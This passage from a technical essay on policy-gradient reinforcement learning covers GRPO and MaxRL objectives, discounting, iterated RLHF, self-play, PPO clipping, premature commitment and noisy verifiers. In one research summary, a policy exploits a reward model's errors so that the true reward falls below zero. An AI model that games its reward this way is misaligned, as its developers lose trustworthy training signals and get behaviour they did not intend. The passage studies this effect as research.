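|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 3.7 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives extra weight both to questions the model almost always gets right and to those it almost always gets wrong, while MaxRL and the logarithm give extra weight only to the hard ones.

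Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any $h$ over the simplest one, $h(p)=p$. If a model is flexible enough to answer every question correctly with certainty, doing so maximizes all of these objectives. But they can rank imperfect models differently. Suppose one model answers two questions correctly with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and another with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3. Expected reward and the arcsine objective both rank the first model higher, while the logarithm ranks the second higher. Each objective is a fixed function of the model's parameters, but the choice of training method partly determines which objective is used.

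The choice can matter a good deal in practice. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment that trained a small model to solve mazes, using a million different ones. A variant of REINFORCE that sampled 128 attempts per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4 attempts. On mathematics problems, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four tests for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. These results are consistent with Davis and Recht's point about a shared ideal maximum, because none of the models came close to that maximum.

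An entropy bonus is another common change to the objective. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and the bonus discourages the policy from settling on a few actions too early. The new objective is

$$L(\theta)=J(\theta)+\lambda H(\pi_\theta),\qquad H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bonus. For a single action, the bonus amounts to an extra reward of $-\lambda\log\pi(a)$, which shrinks as the action becomes more common. An output's score therefore changes during training, but the score of a whole parameter setting does not, because $H$ depends only on the current policy. With $\lambda=0.1$, the best policy in the three-action example picks C about 97.6% of the time instead of always.

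Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, show both the benefit and the drawback of such bonuses. They simulate a car that starts on the higher of two valley floors and gets more reward on the lower one. Its controller has only two parameters. Without a bonus, the expected total reward has a global maximum of 71.8 and a separate local maximum of 62.2, where gradient ascent could get stuck. A bonus for visiting many different positions, with a weight of 0.1, removes the local maximum, and the best policy under the new objective still earns 71.7. With a weight of 1, the best policy under the new objective earns only 68.6. In practice, the gradient estimate for such a bonus often leaves out part of the policy's effect on the bonus, so training follows the new objective only approximately.

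### When training cannot find the maximum

Local maxima like the car's are a common problem for gradient methods, including those used in supervised training of neural networks. On-policy training has the further problem that estimating the slope of $J$ can require samples that the current policy almost never produces.

Bolland and colleagues demonstrate this with a corridor of 15 tiles. The learner starts at one end and receives a reward of 100 for reaching the other. Its policy has a single parameter, the probability of trying to move right, and each attempted move fails 70% of the time. The expected reward is highest when the policy always tries to move right, and its slope is zero nowhere else. But the learner estimates the slope from eight runs of 100 steps each. If it rarely tries to move right, usually none of the runs reaches the target, and the estimate is exactly zero, which the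 learner cannot distinguish from having reached the maximum. Entropy bonuses made updates toward the best policy more likely in this example, without changing which policy was best.

Changing the weight on rare successes can also help, as long as some successes occur. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* compares objectives on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, with a reward of 1 for naming the right class. REINFORCE made almost no progress even with a very large number of guesses per image, while supervised training improved steadily. MaxRL relied on the same rare correct guesses as REINFORCE, but came close to supervised training when it sampled enough guesses. Much of REINFORCE's failure was therefore due to how little weight it gives rare successes.

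MaxRL's update is also zero if no sampled answer is correct. Davis and Recht conclude that no refinement of the policy gradient can make progress if neither the model nor its developers can produce correct answers. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million attempts. $J$ has a nonzero slope, but with groups of 16 the model would need about 62,500 groups, on average, to produce one correct answer. DeepSeek's run gave its model each question only about 1.6 times, so such a model would almost certainly never receive a reward for that problem unless training on other questions first made success more likely.

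## Updates and objectives that are not fixed

The methods described so far all follow, on average, the gradient of some fixed function. In some other methods, the update is not the gradient of any function, or it follows the gradient of a function that changes during training.

### A missing discount factor

Many reinforcement learning methods discount later rewards, so that a reward arriving $t$ steps into a run counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its value, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The gradient of the discounted expected reward is

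$$\nabla J_\gamma=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$, and $Q_\gamma$ is the discounted reward to expect from that step on. The discount enters twice, once inside $Q_\gamma$ and once as the outer factor $\gamma^t$, which gives late actions less weight. Most implementations leave out the outer factor. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that what remains need not be the gradient of any function.

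Their example has two states. In the first, the learner continues with probability $p$ or quits with nothing. If it continues, it reaches the second state, where it collects a reward of 1 with probability $q$. The parameter $\theta_1$ sets $p$, and $\theta_2$ sets $q$. Without the outer factor, the expected updates to the two parameters are

$$F_1=\gamma\,p'\,q,\qquad F_2=p\,q'$$

where $p'$ and $q'$ are the derivatives of $p$ and $q$ with respect to their own parameters. Suppose $F_1$ and $F_2$ were the slopes of a single smooth function. The order in which one differentiates such a function makes no difference, so the derivative of $F_1$ with respect to $\theta_2$ would have to equal the derivative of $F_2$ with respect to $\theta_1$. But the former is $\gamma p'q'$ and the latter is $p'q'$, which differ whenever $\gamma$ is below 1.

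The mismatch is greatest at $\gamma=0$. Changing $\theta_1$ changes how often the learner reaches the second state, and so changes the size of the update to $\theta_2$. The update to $\theta_1$ is zero whatever the value of $\theta_2$, because the reward comes one step later and is given no weight. No function can have these updates as its slopes. Suppose one did, and start at $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$. Raising $q$ to 0.9 would increase the function by $0.9\times0.8=0.72$. Lowering $p$ to 0.1 would leave it unchanged, and lowering $q$ back to 0.1 would reduce it by only $0.1\times0.8=0.08$. Raising $p$ back to 0.9 would also leave it unchanged, so the function would be 0.64 higher than it was at the same point.

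Nota and Thomas also show how badly such an update can go wrong. In another example, a single parameter sets the probability $p$ of going left in every state. Going left at the first choice gives a reward of 1, and going left at the second gives −2 but leads to a reward of 100. Going right gives the negative of these rewards. With $\gamma=0$, the correct gradient counts only the first choice and equals $2p(1-p)$, which favors left. Without the outer factor, the second choice adds $-4p(1-p)$, since the discount inside $Q_\gamma$ removes the 100 that follows. The sum is negative, so the learner moves toward always going right, which is the worst possible policy with or without discounting. Because there is only one parameter, this update is the gradient of a function, $-2p$, but that function is unrelated to the goal, so an update can be a gradient and still lead to a bad policy. Nota and Thomas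 say that similar examples exist for discounts of 0.99 and above if the task is long enough.

They then checked the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library and found that all of them leave out the outer factor. Only one of the accompanying papers mentions the omission, and two misstate which gradient their update follows.

These algorithms still work well in practice, for reasons that are partly understood. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that the shortcut still leads to the best policy if each state has its own parameters and any state can be the starting one. The theorem doesn't cover the example with left and right, because its states share a parameter, as they do in a neural network. For more general policies, the paper shows that the error in the update's direction shrinks at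 least in proportion to $1-\gamma$. With the correct gradient, the network would also learn almost nothing from late situations. At $\gamma=0.99$, an action at step 1,000 gets about 0.00004 times the weight of the first action. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) suggests treating the omission as an additional training task.

At $\gamma=1$ the outer factor is 1, so leaving it out changes nothing, and the two-state update is the gradient of the expected reward, $pq$. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks for language models use $\gamma=1$. They can because every answer ends, which keeps the total reward finite. With one reward at the end, a lower discount factor would penalize longer answers. At $\gamma=0.999$, a correct answer of 5,000 tokens would receive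 less than 1% of its undiscounted reward.

However, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that several implementations keep a discount slightly below 1 when they estimate each token's advantage, to reduce noise. This puts a discount inside the advantage estimate without a matching factor outside it, so the asymmetry can return, though it should be small. GRPO avoids the problem by giving every token in an answer the same advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says discounting may matter again for agents that browse the web or run code over many separate steps.

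### Reward models that change with the policy

In most current language-model training, the reward may cause difficulty if it comes from a model instead of a fixed checker, but the update does not. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy trains against its predictions. As the policy changes, it writes answers unlike those that people compared. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that even unlimited comparisons of the old answers would not solve this, because the reward model that best fits those answers can fit the new ones poorly. Developers therefore often collect comparisons of new answers and retrain the reward model.

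Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this procedure with a policy of 410 million parameters. A much larger reward model replaced the human judges and provided a "true" reward to compare with the reward that the policy was trained on. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. After four rounds this collapse no longer occurred, although the gains shrank after about the third round. The best results came from restarting the policy from the original model each round and training the reward model on all the comparisons so far. When each round instead started from the latest policy, the policy exploited the reward model's errors again in the second round, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

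Here the training objective itself changes. The same parameters can score differently in round one and round four, and their score in round four depends on what the earlier policies generated. The true reward stays fixed, but training always optimizes an estimate of it.

One can construct a larger fixed function by treating the reward model and the policy as parts of one problem. *SAIL* (2024) does this by requiring the policy to be optimal for the current reward model under a KL penalty. Each policy then corresponds to a reward model, so only one set of parameters remains. The objective becomes the error in predicting people's preferences between answers that the policy itself writes. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends this to rankings of several answers and derives the gradient, which has the same two terms as in the work of Cyffers and colleagues,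 one for the loss and one for the data.

This function is fixed as long as people's preferences are. But a policy can also reduce the error by writing pairs of answers that are easy to tell apart, just as the forecaster could gain by making the coin more predictable. Most developers also don't optimize this function. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) describes most existing procedures as heuristic and says that the two-level version takes a lot of computation.

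### Self-play

In self-play, a model trains against a copy of itself or against other models that are also learning, so a strategy's expected reward depends on the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper does well against an opponent who favors rock but does badly once that opponent switches to scissors.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way on tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker game and a negotiation game. One model played both sides, with its role specified in the prompt. Over 400 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight reasoning tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training included no problems from those tests. Imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the score only to 39.7%. Training against fixed opponents, which gives the learner a fixed objective, also did worse than self-play.

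This model plays both sides of a zero-sum game, so the total reward is zero for every parameter setting and its gradient is always zero. The update instead raises each side's reward while treating the other side's play as fixed. Because both sides use the same parameters, each update also changes the opponent.

Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, explain when such updates follow a single function. In their simplest case, one player chooses a number $x$ to make the product $xy$ small, and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. If both follow their own gradients, then

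$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x$$

The players circle the origin forever, or spiral outward if their steps have finite size. As in the two-state example, we can test whether the updates follow the slopes of a single function. The derivative of the first expression with respect to $y$ is $-1$, and that of the second with respect to $x$ is $+1$, so no function has the two expressions as its slopes. The circular motion also rules out such a function, because a path that keeps climbing a function can never return to its starting point.

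The fixed function $\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$, which depends on both players, has its minimum at the game's equilibrium, the origin. Gradient descent on this function would reach the equilibrium, but ordinary self-play moves along its contour lines and never reduces its value. If a game's cross-derivatives match, it is a potential game, and all players together follow the gradient of one function. This can happen even in a zero-sum game. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) gives an example in which neither player's slope depends on what the other does, so the joint update is the gradient of $x^2-y^2$.

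Production systems don't have to fit either pattern. OpenAI's GPT-Red (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) trains an attacker together with a varied group of defenders, which earn rewards for completing their own tasks as well as for resisting attacks.

One can still describe self-play as a search over fixed candidates if each candidate is a complete set of players. The expected results of each set are fixed before training starts. But each player has its own result, and a change that improves one player's result can worsen another's, so the search has no single ranking to follow.

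### Curricula and prompt filters

Many systems choose training questions according to how well the model currently does on them. The mix of questions then changes during training, often without changing the objective.

DAPO, for example, filters out questions whose answers are all right or all wrong and replaces them with others. Those questions would have contributed nothing to the update under GRPO, so replacing them makes the average update longer without changing its direction. If two thirds of the questions are uninformative, the average update becomes three times as long. Apart from DAPO's other changes, the model still climbs GRPO's fixed function, but in larger steps.

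A similar argument covers any curriculum that samples each question with a weight $w(p)$ that depends only on the model's chance $p$ of answering it correctly. The weight multiplies $\nabla p$, so the average update still follows the gradient of a fixed function of the kind that Davis and Recht describe, with an $h$ whose derivative is $w$. For instance, favoring questions of medium difficulty with $w(p)=p(1-p)$ gives $h(p)=p^2/2-p^3/3$. Davis and Recht also give an example in which the model answers a question until it has a set number of correct answers, then trains on those. A question with a 1% success rate requires 100 times as many attempts as one the model always gets right, yet the average update is exactly the gradient of $\log p$.

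The argument fails if the weight of one question depends on success at another. Suppose a curriculum presents a hard question more often as the model gets better at an easy one, but always presents the easy one equally often. Progress on the easy question then affects the hard question's update, but not the reverse. As in Nota and Thomas's two-state example, this asymmetry means that the update is not the gradient of any single function. If a curriculum never returns to an earlier level, the update also depends on history, because two identical models can receive different questions if one of them was once better than it is now.

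A curriculum changes only how much weight each question gets. It does not change the chance that a given parameter setting answers a given question correctly.

### Clipped surrogates

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy gradient method, makes several updates with each batch of rollouts. To keep the policy from moving too far on old data, it replaces expected reward with a surrogate objective:

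$$L(\theta,\theta_{\text{old}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}\Big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\Big],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y)}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the checkpoint that generated the batch, $A$ is the advantage of output $y$ under that checkpoint, and the clip function keeps the ratio $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If $A$ is positive, raising the probability of $y$ by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ does not increase the objective further. GRPO uses the same clipping.

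In the three-action example, action C starts with a probability of 0.01. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, raising that probability above 0.012 before the next batch does not increase the surrogate any further. If the probability rose by the full 20% with each batch, it would take 22 batches to pass one half.

Each new batch brings a new checkpoint and new advantages, so the surrogate changes. Nota and Thomas stress that the gradient of a surrogate on one fixed batch differs from the update that results as the sampling policy changes. The surrogate is fixed when treated as a function of both $\theta$ and $\theta_{\text{old}}$, like the decoupled risk of Perdomo and colleagues. But this function can't rank models, because when $\theta=\theta_{\text{old}}$, every ratio is 1 and the surrogate equals the average advantage, which is zero for every policy.

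The ranking comes from expected reward, $J$, which stays fixed. The surrogate's slope equals the slope of $J$ at the start of each batch, then drifts away from it during the later updates. So PPO optimizes $J$ through a series of temporary approximations, and clipping limits how far it relies on each one.

### Environments that react to the policy

The environment may also respond to the policy. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, mentions recommendation systems, whose repeated suggestions change what users like. Mandal and colleagues define performative reinforcement learning as a setting in which both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states depend on the deployed policy.

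They give an example with one state and two actions, $a$ and $b$. A policy that picks $a$ with probability $\theta$ receives a reward of $\tfrac12-\varepsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $\tfrac12+\varepsilon\theta$ for $b$. Its expected reward is therefore

$$V(\theta)=\tfrac12+\varepsilon\,\theta(1-2\theta)$$

This function is fixed, and its maximum, at $\theta=\tfrac14$, is 0.525 when $\varepsilon=0.2$. But for a learner that takes the current rewards as given, $b$ is always at least as good as $a$, so it reduces $\theta$ to 0, where it earns only 0.5. This happens even if it starts at the best policy. Maximizing the fixed function requires knowing how the environment will react, and a policy gradient computed from rewards in the current environment leaves that reaction out.

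Most work on this problem has aimed for stable policies, which are optimal in the environment they produce. Chen and Huang instead try to maximize the equivalent of $V$ directly. Stability is not always possible. Farina and Perdomo proved that random mixtures of models restore it for predictions, but Mandal (2026) shows in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* that this result does not extend to policies that change how the environment moves from one situation to the next. In an environment Mandal constructs, every mixture falls short of stability by at least a fixed amount. Only a weaker, local form of stability is always attainable.

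All of this assumes that the environment responds only to the current policy. That assumption fails when years of recommendations have shifted users' tastes, because those tastes do not return to what they were when the company installs a new model. The expected reward of a parameter setting is then defined only for a given state of the environment. A function of both the parameters and the state can still be fixed, but the learner can't freely choose the state in which it tries a policy, because its earlier policies helped create the current one. Even a complete model then has a score that depends on the path of training, and by Demski's criteria the learner is engaged in control.

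## How early samples can decide where training ends

Even with a fixed objective, chance events early in training can determine which policy the learner ends up with. Suppose a learner happens to sample one action several times at the start, and each sample makes that action more probable. The learner then samples it more often, which raises its probability again, and the alternatives can become so rare that the learner stops trying them.

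### Picking the worse arm forever

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, found this cycle in a very simple problem. A learner repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, or arms, one of which always pays 1 and the other 0. A single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ of choosing the better arm. The learner uses natural policy gradient with a baseline $b$ and updates after every pull:

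$$\Delta\theta=\begin{cases}\alpha(1-b)/p & \text{after pulling the better arm}\\ \alpha b/(1-p) & \text{after pulling the worse arm}\end{cases}$$

The divisions compensate for how rarely the learner samples an improbable arm. The average change in $\theta$, weighted by each arm's probability, is exactly $\alpha$ for any baseline, so on average $\theta$ moves toward the better arm. But if $b=-1$, even a reward of 0 is above the baseline, so pulling the worse arm lowers $\theta$ and makes the learner more likely to pull that arm again.

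Suppose the learner starts at $p=0.5$ with a learning rate of 0.5. It has a 50% chance of pulling the worse arm first. If it keeps pulling that arm, the chance of doing so again rises to 73%, then 84%, 91% and 94%. These probabilities approach 1 so quickly that the product of all of them, including the first 50%, is about 0.24, so the learner never tries the better arm in nearly one run in four. If it always chose each arm with probability 0.5, the chance of even 20 bad pulls in a row would be about one in a million.

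The average update is still in the right direction because of rare, very large corrections. At $p=0.001$, a single pull of the better arm would raise $\theta$ by 1,000, but most learners with that $p$ never pull it.

Chung and colleagues proved that training can settle permanently on the worse arm for any fixed negative baseline and any positive learning rate. They simulated 100 runs at each of three learning rates, and training settled on the worse arm in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the lowest rate to the highest.

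Any baseline between 0 and 1 solves this problem, because both kinds of pull then raise $\theta$. Variance does not explain the failures, although the usual argument for baselines is that they reduce the variance of the updates. In a problem with three arms whose rewards are 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues compared two baselines at equal distances above and below the one that minimizes variance. Both gave updates with the same variance. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs found the best arm, while some runs with the lower one settled on the arm with reward 0.7.

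The least-variance baseline can fail in the same problem. A baseline between the two highest rewards always succeeds, despite its larger variance, because pulling any suboptimal arm then makes that arm less probable. But choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly what the two highest rewards are.

### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, measure how strongly a method reacts to a run of identical samples. Imagine that the learner samples action $a$ at every step. The committal rate describes how fast the total probability of all other actions, $1-\pi_t(a)$, would then shrink:

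$$\kappa(a)=\sup\{\,s\ge 0:\ t^{s}\,[1-\pi_t(a)]\ \text{stays bounded as}\ t\to\infty\,\}$$

The rate is 1 if the remaining probability shrinks like $1/t$, 2 if it shrinks like $1/t^2$, and infinite if it shrinks exponentially.

A method can get stuck on a suboptimal action forever if its committal rate for that action exceeds 1. The chance of sampling $a$ forever is the product of all the $\pi_t(a)$, which is positive only if the probabilities of choosing another action, $1-\pi_t(a)$, have a finite sum. Their sum is finite if they shrink like $1/t^{1.1}$, but not if they shrink like $1/t$.

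With positive rewards and no baseline, the ordinary softmax gradient has a rate of exactly 1. Sampling $a$ raises its logit by $\alpha\,r(a)(1-\pi(a))$, so the increases shrink as $\pi(a)$ approaches 1. The remaining probability falls only like $1/t$, which is slow enough that the learner is certain to try another action eventually. The natural gradient raises the logit by $\alpha\,r(a)/\pi(a)$, which never drops below $\alpha\,r(a)$, so the remaining probability falls exponentially and the rate is infinite.

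In the earlier three-action example, the best action, C, starts with a probability of 0.01. With exact gradients, the natural gradient made C the most probable action after about 85 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. If the learner instead samples one action per step and uses no baseline, it has at least an 81% chance of never sampling C.

Mei and colleagues prove that expected reward under the ordinary gradient converges in probability to the best possible value. They describe this convergence as almost sure, meaning that it fails with probability zero. Their results assume noise-free rewards. A low committal rate is not enough by itself, since a learner that never updates has a rate of zero and learns nothing.

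Sampling thus reverses the ranking of the two methods. With exact gradients, the natural gradient approaches the best policy exponentially fast, while the ordinary gradient's shortfall shrinks only like $1/t$. Mei and colleagues study a broad class of methods that commit to some worse action as fast as to the best one. They prove that, with sampling, such a method can either be certain to converge to the best policy or have a chance of converging faster than $1/t$, but not both.

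Repeating the training reduces the risk. If each run fails independently 20% of the time, all five runs fail only about 0.03% of the time. Mei and colleagues suggest that the trade-off explains why the results of methods such as PPO, which they regard as based on the natural gradient, vary so much between random seeds. That explanation is incomplete, because these methods normally subtract a baseline, and baselines can change the committal rate.

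*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural gradient almost surely reaches the best action if the baseline is the current expected reward. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without this baseline, but the baseline shrinks the updates from an action that already dominates. If $\pi(a)$ is close to 1, expected reward is close to $r(a)$, so the advantage of $a$ is close to zero and another sample of it barely changes the policy. This lowers the committal rate from infinity to 1. The learner keeps trying other actions, and once a better one becomes common enough, expected reward rises above $r(a)$ and further samples of $a$ lower its probability.

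Eventual success can still take a very long time. In one simulation with 20 actions, the best action had an average reward of 0.97 and the second best 0.95, with noise of about 3 in either direction. The learner started with an 88% probability of choosing the second-best action and needed about 8 million updates to move away from it. The proof also assumes that the learner is given its exact expected reward, which in practice it has to estimate.

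Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024) looked for premature commitment outside bandit problems in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*. Their learner moves around a square with a nearby goal worth 1 and a distant goal worth 10. They tried 800 random learning rates for REINFORCE, with several kinds of policy. Above the best learning rate, the policy often became nearly deterministic too early, and its performance stayed low for a long time. PPO had the same problem. However, some neural-network policies failed even at low learning rates, which early commitment does not explain.

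### Ties between equally rewarded answers

When several answers earn the same reward, the objective doesn't determine how often the model should give each one. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that, with right-or-wrong rewards, every policy that gives only correct answers has the maximum expected reward. A model that always uses one correct proof scores the same as one that alternates between two, so which policy the model learns depends on the training dynamics.

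The ordinary softmax gradient, unlike the natural gradient, widens the initial lead of one equally rewarded option over another. Barzdukas and colleagues prove this by following the quantity $v_i=e^{-z_i}$ for each option, where $z_i$ is its logit. Under expected updates,

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=-\frac{r_i-J}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

If two options have the same reward, their values of $v$ change at the same rate, so the difference between those values stays constant. The ratio of the options' probabilities is $v_j/v_i$. If both options have the highest reward, both values fall while their difference stays fixed, so this ratio grows.

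Suppose a model gives one correct answer 10% of the time, another correct answer 5% of the time, and a wrong answer 85% of the time. The two correct answers start with $v=10$ and $v=20$. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, these values have fallen to about 0.49 and 10.49. The first answer then has a probability of nearly 95% and the second about 4%, so the ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to more than 21:1. Under the natural gradient, which keeps the ratio at 2:1, the probabilities at the same accuracy would be 66% and 33%.

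Barzdukas and colleagues do not determine how far this process eventually goes, but we can work it out because the expected changes to the logits always sum to zero. As the wrong answer's logit falls without limit, the logit of at least one correct answer must rise without limit, so that answer's $v$ approaches zero. The fixed difference keeps the second answer's $v$ above 10, so only the first answer's $v$ can approach zero, and the first answer's probability approaches 1.

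In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues derive a similar winner-take-all result for GRPO. If $y_i$ is the share of one line of reasoning among the correct answers, then

$$\frac{dy_i}{dt}=c\,y_i\Big(y_i-\sum_j y_j^2\Big)$$

where $c$ is positive as long as the checker is informative. If three correct lines have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the sum of squares is 0.38, so the first line gains and the other two lose. The lines never change rank, and the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. Among wrong lines the effect is reversed. Training suppresses the most common mistake fastest, so the shares of the mistakes even out.

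These equations describe average updates, so the starting model alone determines which line wins. Actual GRPO updates also fluctuate randomly, by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt G$, where $G$ is the group size. Early luck can therefore decide between two lines that start almost equally common, but it is unlikely to overturn a large lead. Under the natural gradient, only these fluctuations can shift the shares of the correct lines.

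### When an unreliable checker reverses learning

Rad and colleagues use the same model to study checkers that make mistakes. Let $D$ be the probability that the checker accepts a correct answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A perfect checker has $D=1$, and a coin flip has $D=0$. The average rewards of correct and wrong answers differ by $D$, and GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards. If $p$ is the model's chance of answering correctly, the expected change is

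$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\alpha\,\frac{D}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2\,(S_{\text{right}}+S_{\text{wrong}})$$

Here $S_{\text{right}}$ is the sum of the squared shares of the correct lines, and $S_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same sum for the wrong lines. Everything except $D$ is positive, so accuracy rises toward 100% if $D$ is positive and falls toward zero if $D$ is negative. At $D=0$, accuracy does not change on average. With a KL penalty, accuracy instead settles at an intermediate level, above the reference model's if $D$ is positive and below it if $D$ is negative.

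The equation also describes how fast the model learns. With a perfect checker and the same mix of lines, accuracy changes about 127 times as fast when it is at 50% as when it is at 1%. An informative but noisy checker slows learning without changing where it ends. At $D=0.5$, the same progress takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker.

In their test on Python tasks, Rad and colleagues trained on 10,239 problems, with groups of eight answers and no KL penalty. They flipped the checker's verdicts at random and ran each setting five times. The model started at about 12.8% accuracy on separate test problems.

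| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | D | Accuracy after 1,410 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The model lost almost all of its ability to solve these problems when trained with a slightly misleading checker. The runs ended while their accuracies were still far apart, so whether they would eventually converge remains untested.

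Of the two runs with $D=0.3$, the one whose checker rejected correct answers did better than the one whose checker accepted wrong answers. Rad and colleagues relate this to their theory's predictions about late training, but those predictions give the opposite order, with faster final progress when the checker never rejects a correct answer. The full equation fits the result at the accuracies in the experiment. For a question that the model answers correctly 15% of the time, $D/\sigma$ is about 1.45 if the checker errs only by rejecting correct answers and 0.69 if it errs only by accepting wrong ones.

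### Comparison with supervised training

Supervised training can also produce different final networks depending on the initial weights or the order of examples, because the loss of a neural network usually has many low points. Reinforcement learning on neural networks has this sensitivity too, and would have it even if the policy did not generate its own training data.

The feedback loop makes later data depend on earlier updates. In the two-armed bandit, each bad pull makes another one more likely, whereas an unlucky batch in supervised training may push the model in a bad direction but doesn't make the next batch more likely to be unlucky. The usual supervised loss for a softmax with one logit per option is also convex, so it has no poor local minimum where training could get stuck. The failures in the bandit therefore can't come from ordinary sensitivity to initialization.

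Chung and colleagues confirmed the cause by separating the sampling from the policy. They showed that the natural gradient converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline if the learner samples every arm often enough, regardless of its current policy, and reweights the results to correct for the mismatch. They conclude that treating reinforcement learning as black-box optimization of $J(\theta)$ may not be enough to design good methods, because the current parameters affect the data and, through it, all later parameters.

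An earlier comparison, by Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, trained the same small model in both ways. The model sees one of two situations and must choose the matching action out of two. Its parameters include a shared preference for one action over the other, so learning the right response in one situation interferes with the other. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the chances of a correct choice in the two situations. Under expected policy gradient updates,

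$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt}=J_1(1-J_1)\big[2J_1(1-J_1)-J_2(1-J_2)\big]$$

and supervised training on the correct actions gives

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt}=J_1(1-J_1)\big[2(1-J_1)-(1-J_2)\big]$$

with the corresponding equations for $J_2$. The policy gradient has an extra factor of $J_1$ or $J_2$ in each term inside the brackets, because the learner generates correct actions only as often as its policy chooses them. If $J_1=0.1$ and $J_2=0.3$, supervised training improves both. The policy gradient improves $J_2$ and makes $J_1$ worse. Once the model has mastered the second situation, it has to learn the first from very rare successes, and overall performance stays on a plateau.

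When Schaul and colleagues started such models at low performance, 20% of the on-policy runs passed through a plateau, where progress slowed to a hundred-thousandth of a unit or less per unit of time. The plateaus disappeared with supervised training, with actions sampled uniformly at random, or with separate parameters for each situation, so they require both interference and self-generated data. With eight situations, training passed through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before.

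Unlike the trap in the two-armed bandit, these plateaus appear even with exact expected updates, so they do not require bad luck. The small model can still eventually reach the best policy. But training runs have limited budgets, so training may end while a model is on a plateau, with some skills learned and others barely started.

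## The closed-form optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning

When the reinforcement learning objective includes a KL penalty, a single distribution over outputs maximizes it, and a short formula gives that distribution in terms of the reference policy and the rewards. Training moves the policy toward this distribution, though nobody can predict exactly where a particular run will stop.

For one prompt, the objective is

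$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Combining the reward and the penalty into one sum gives

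$$J_\beta(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Call its sum $Z$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

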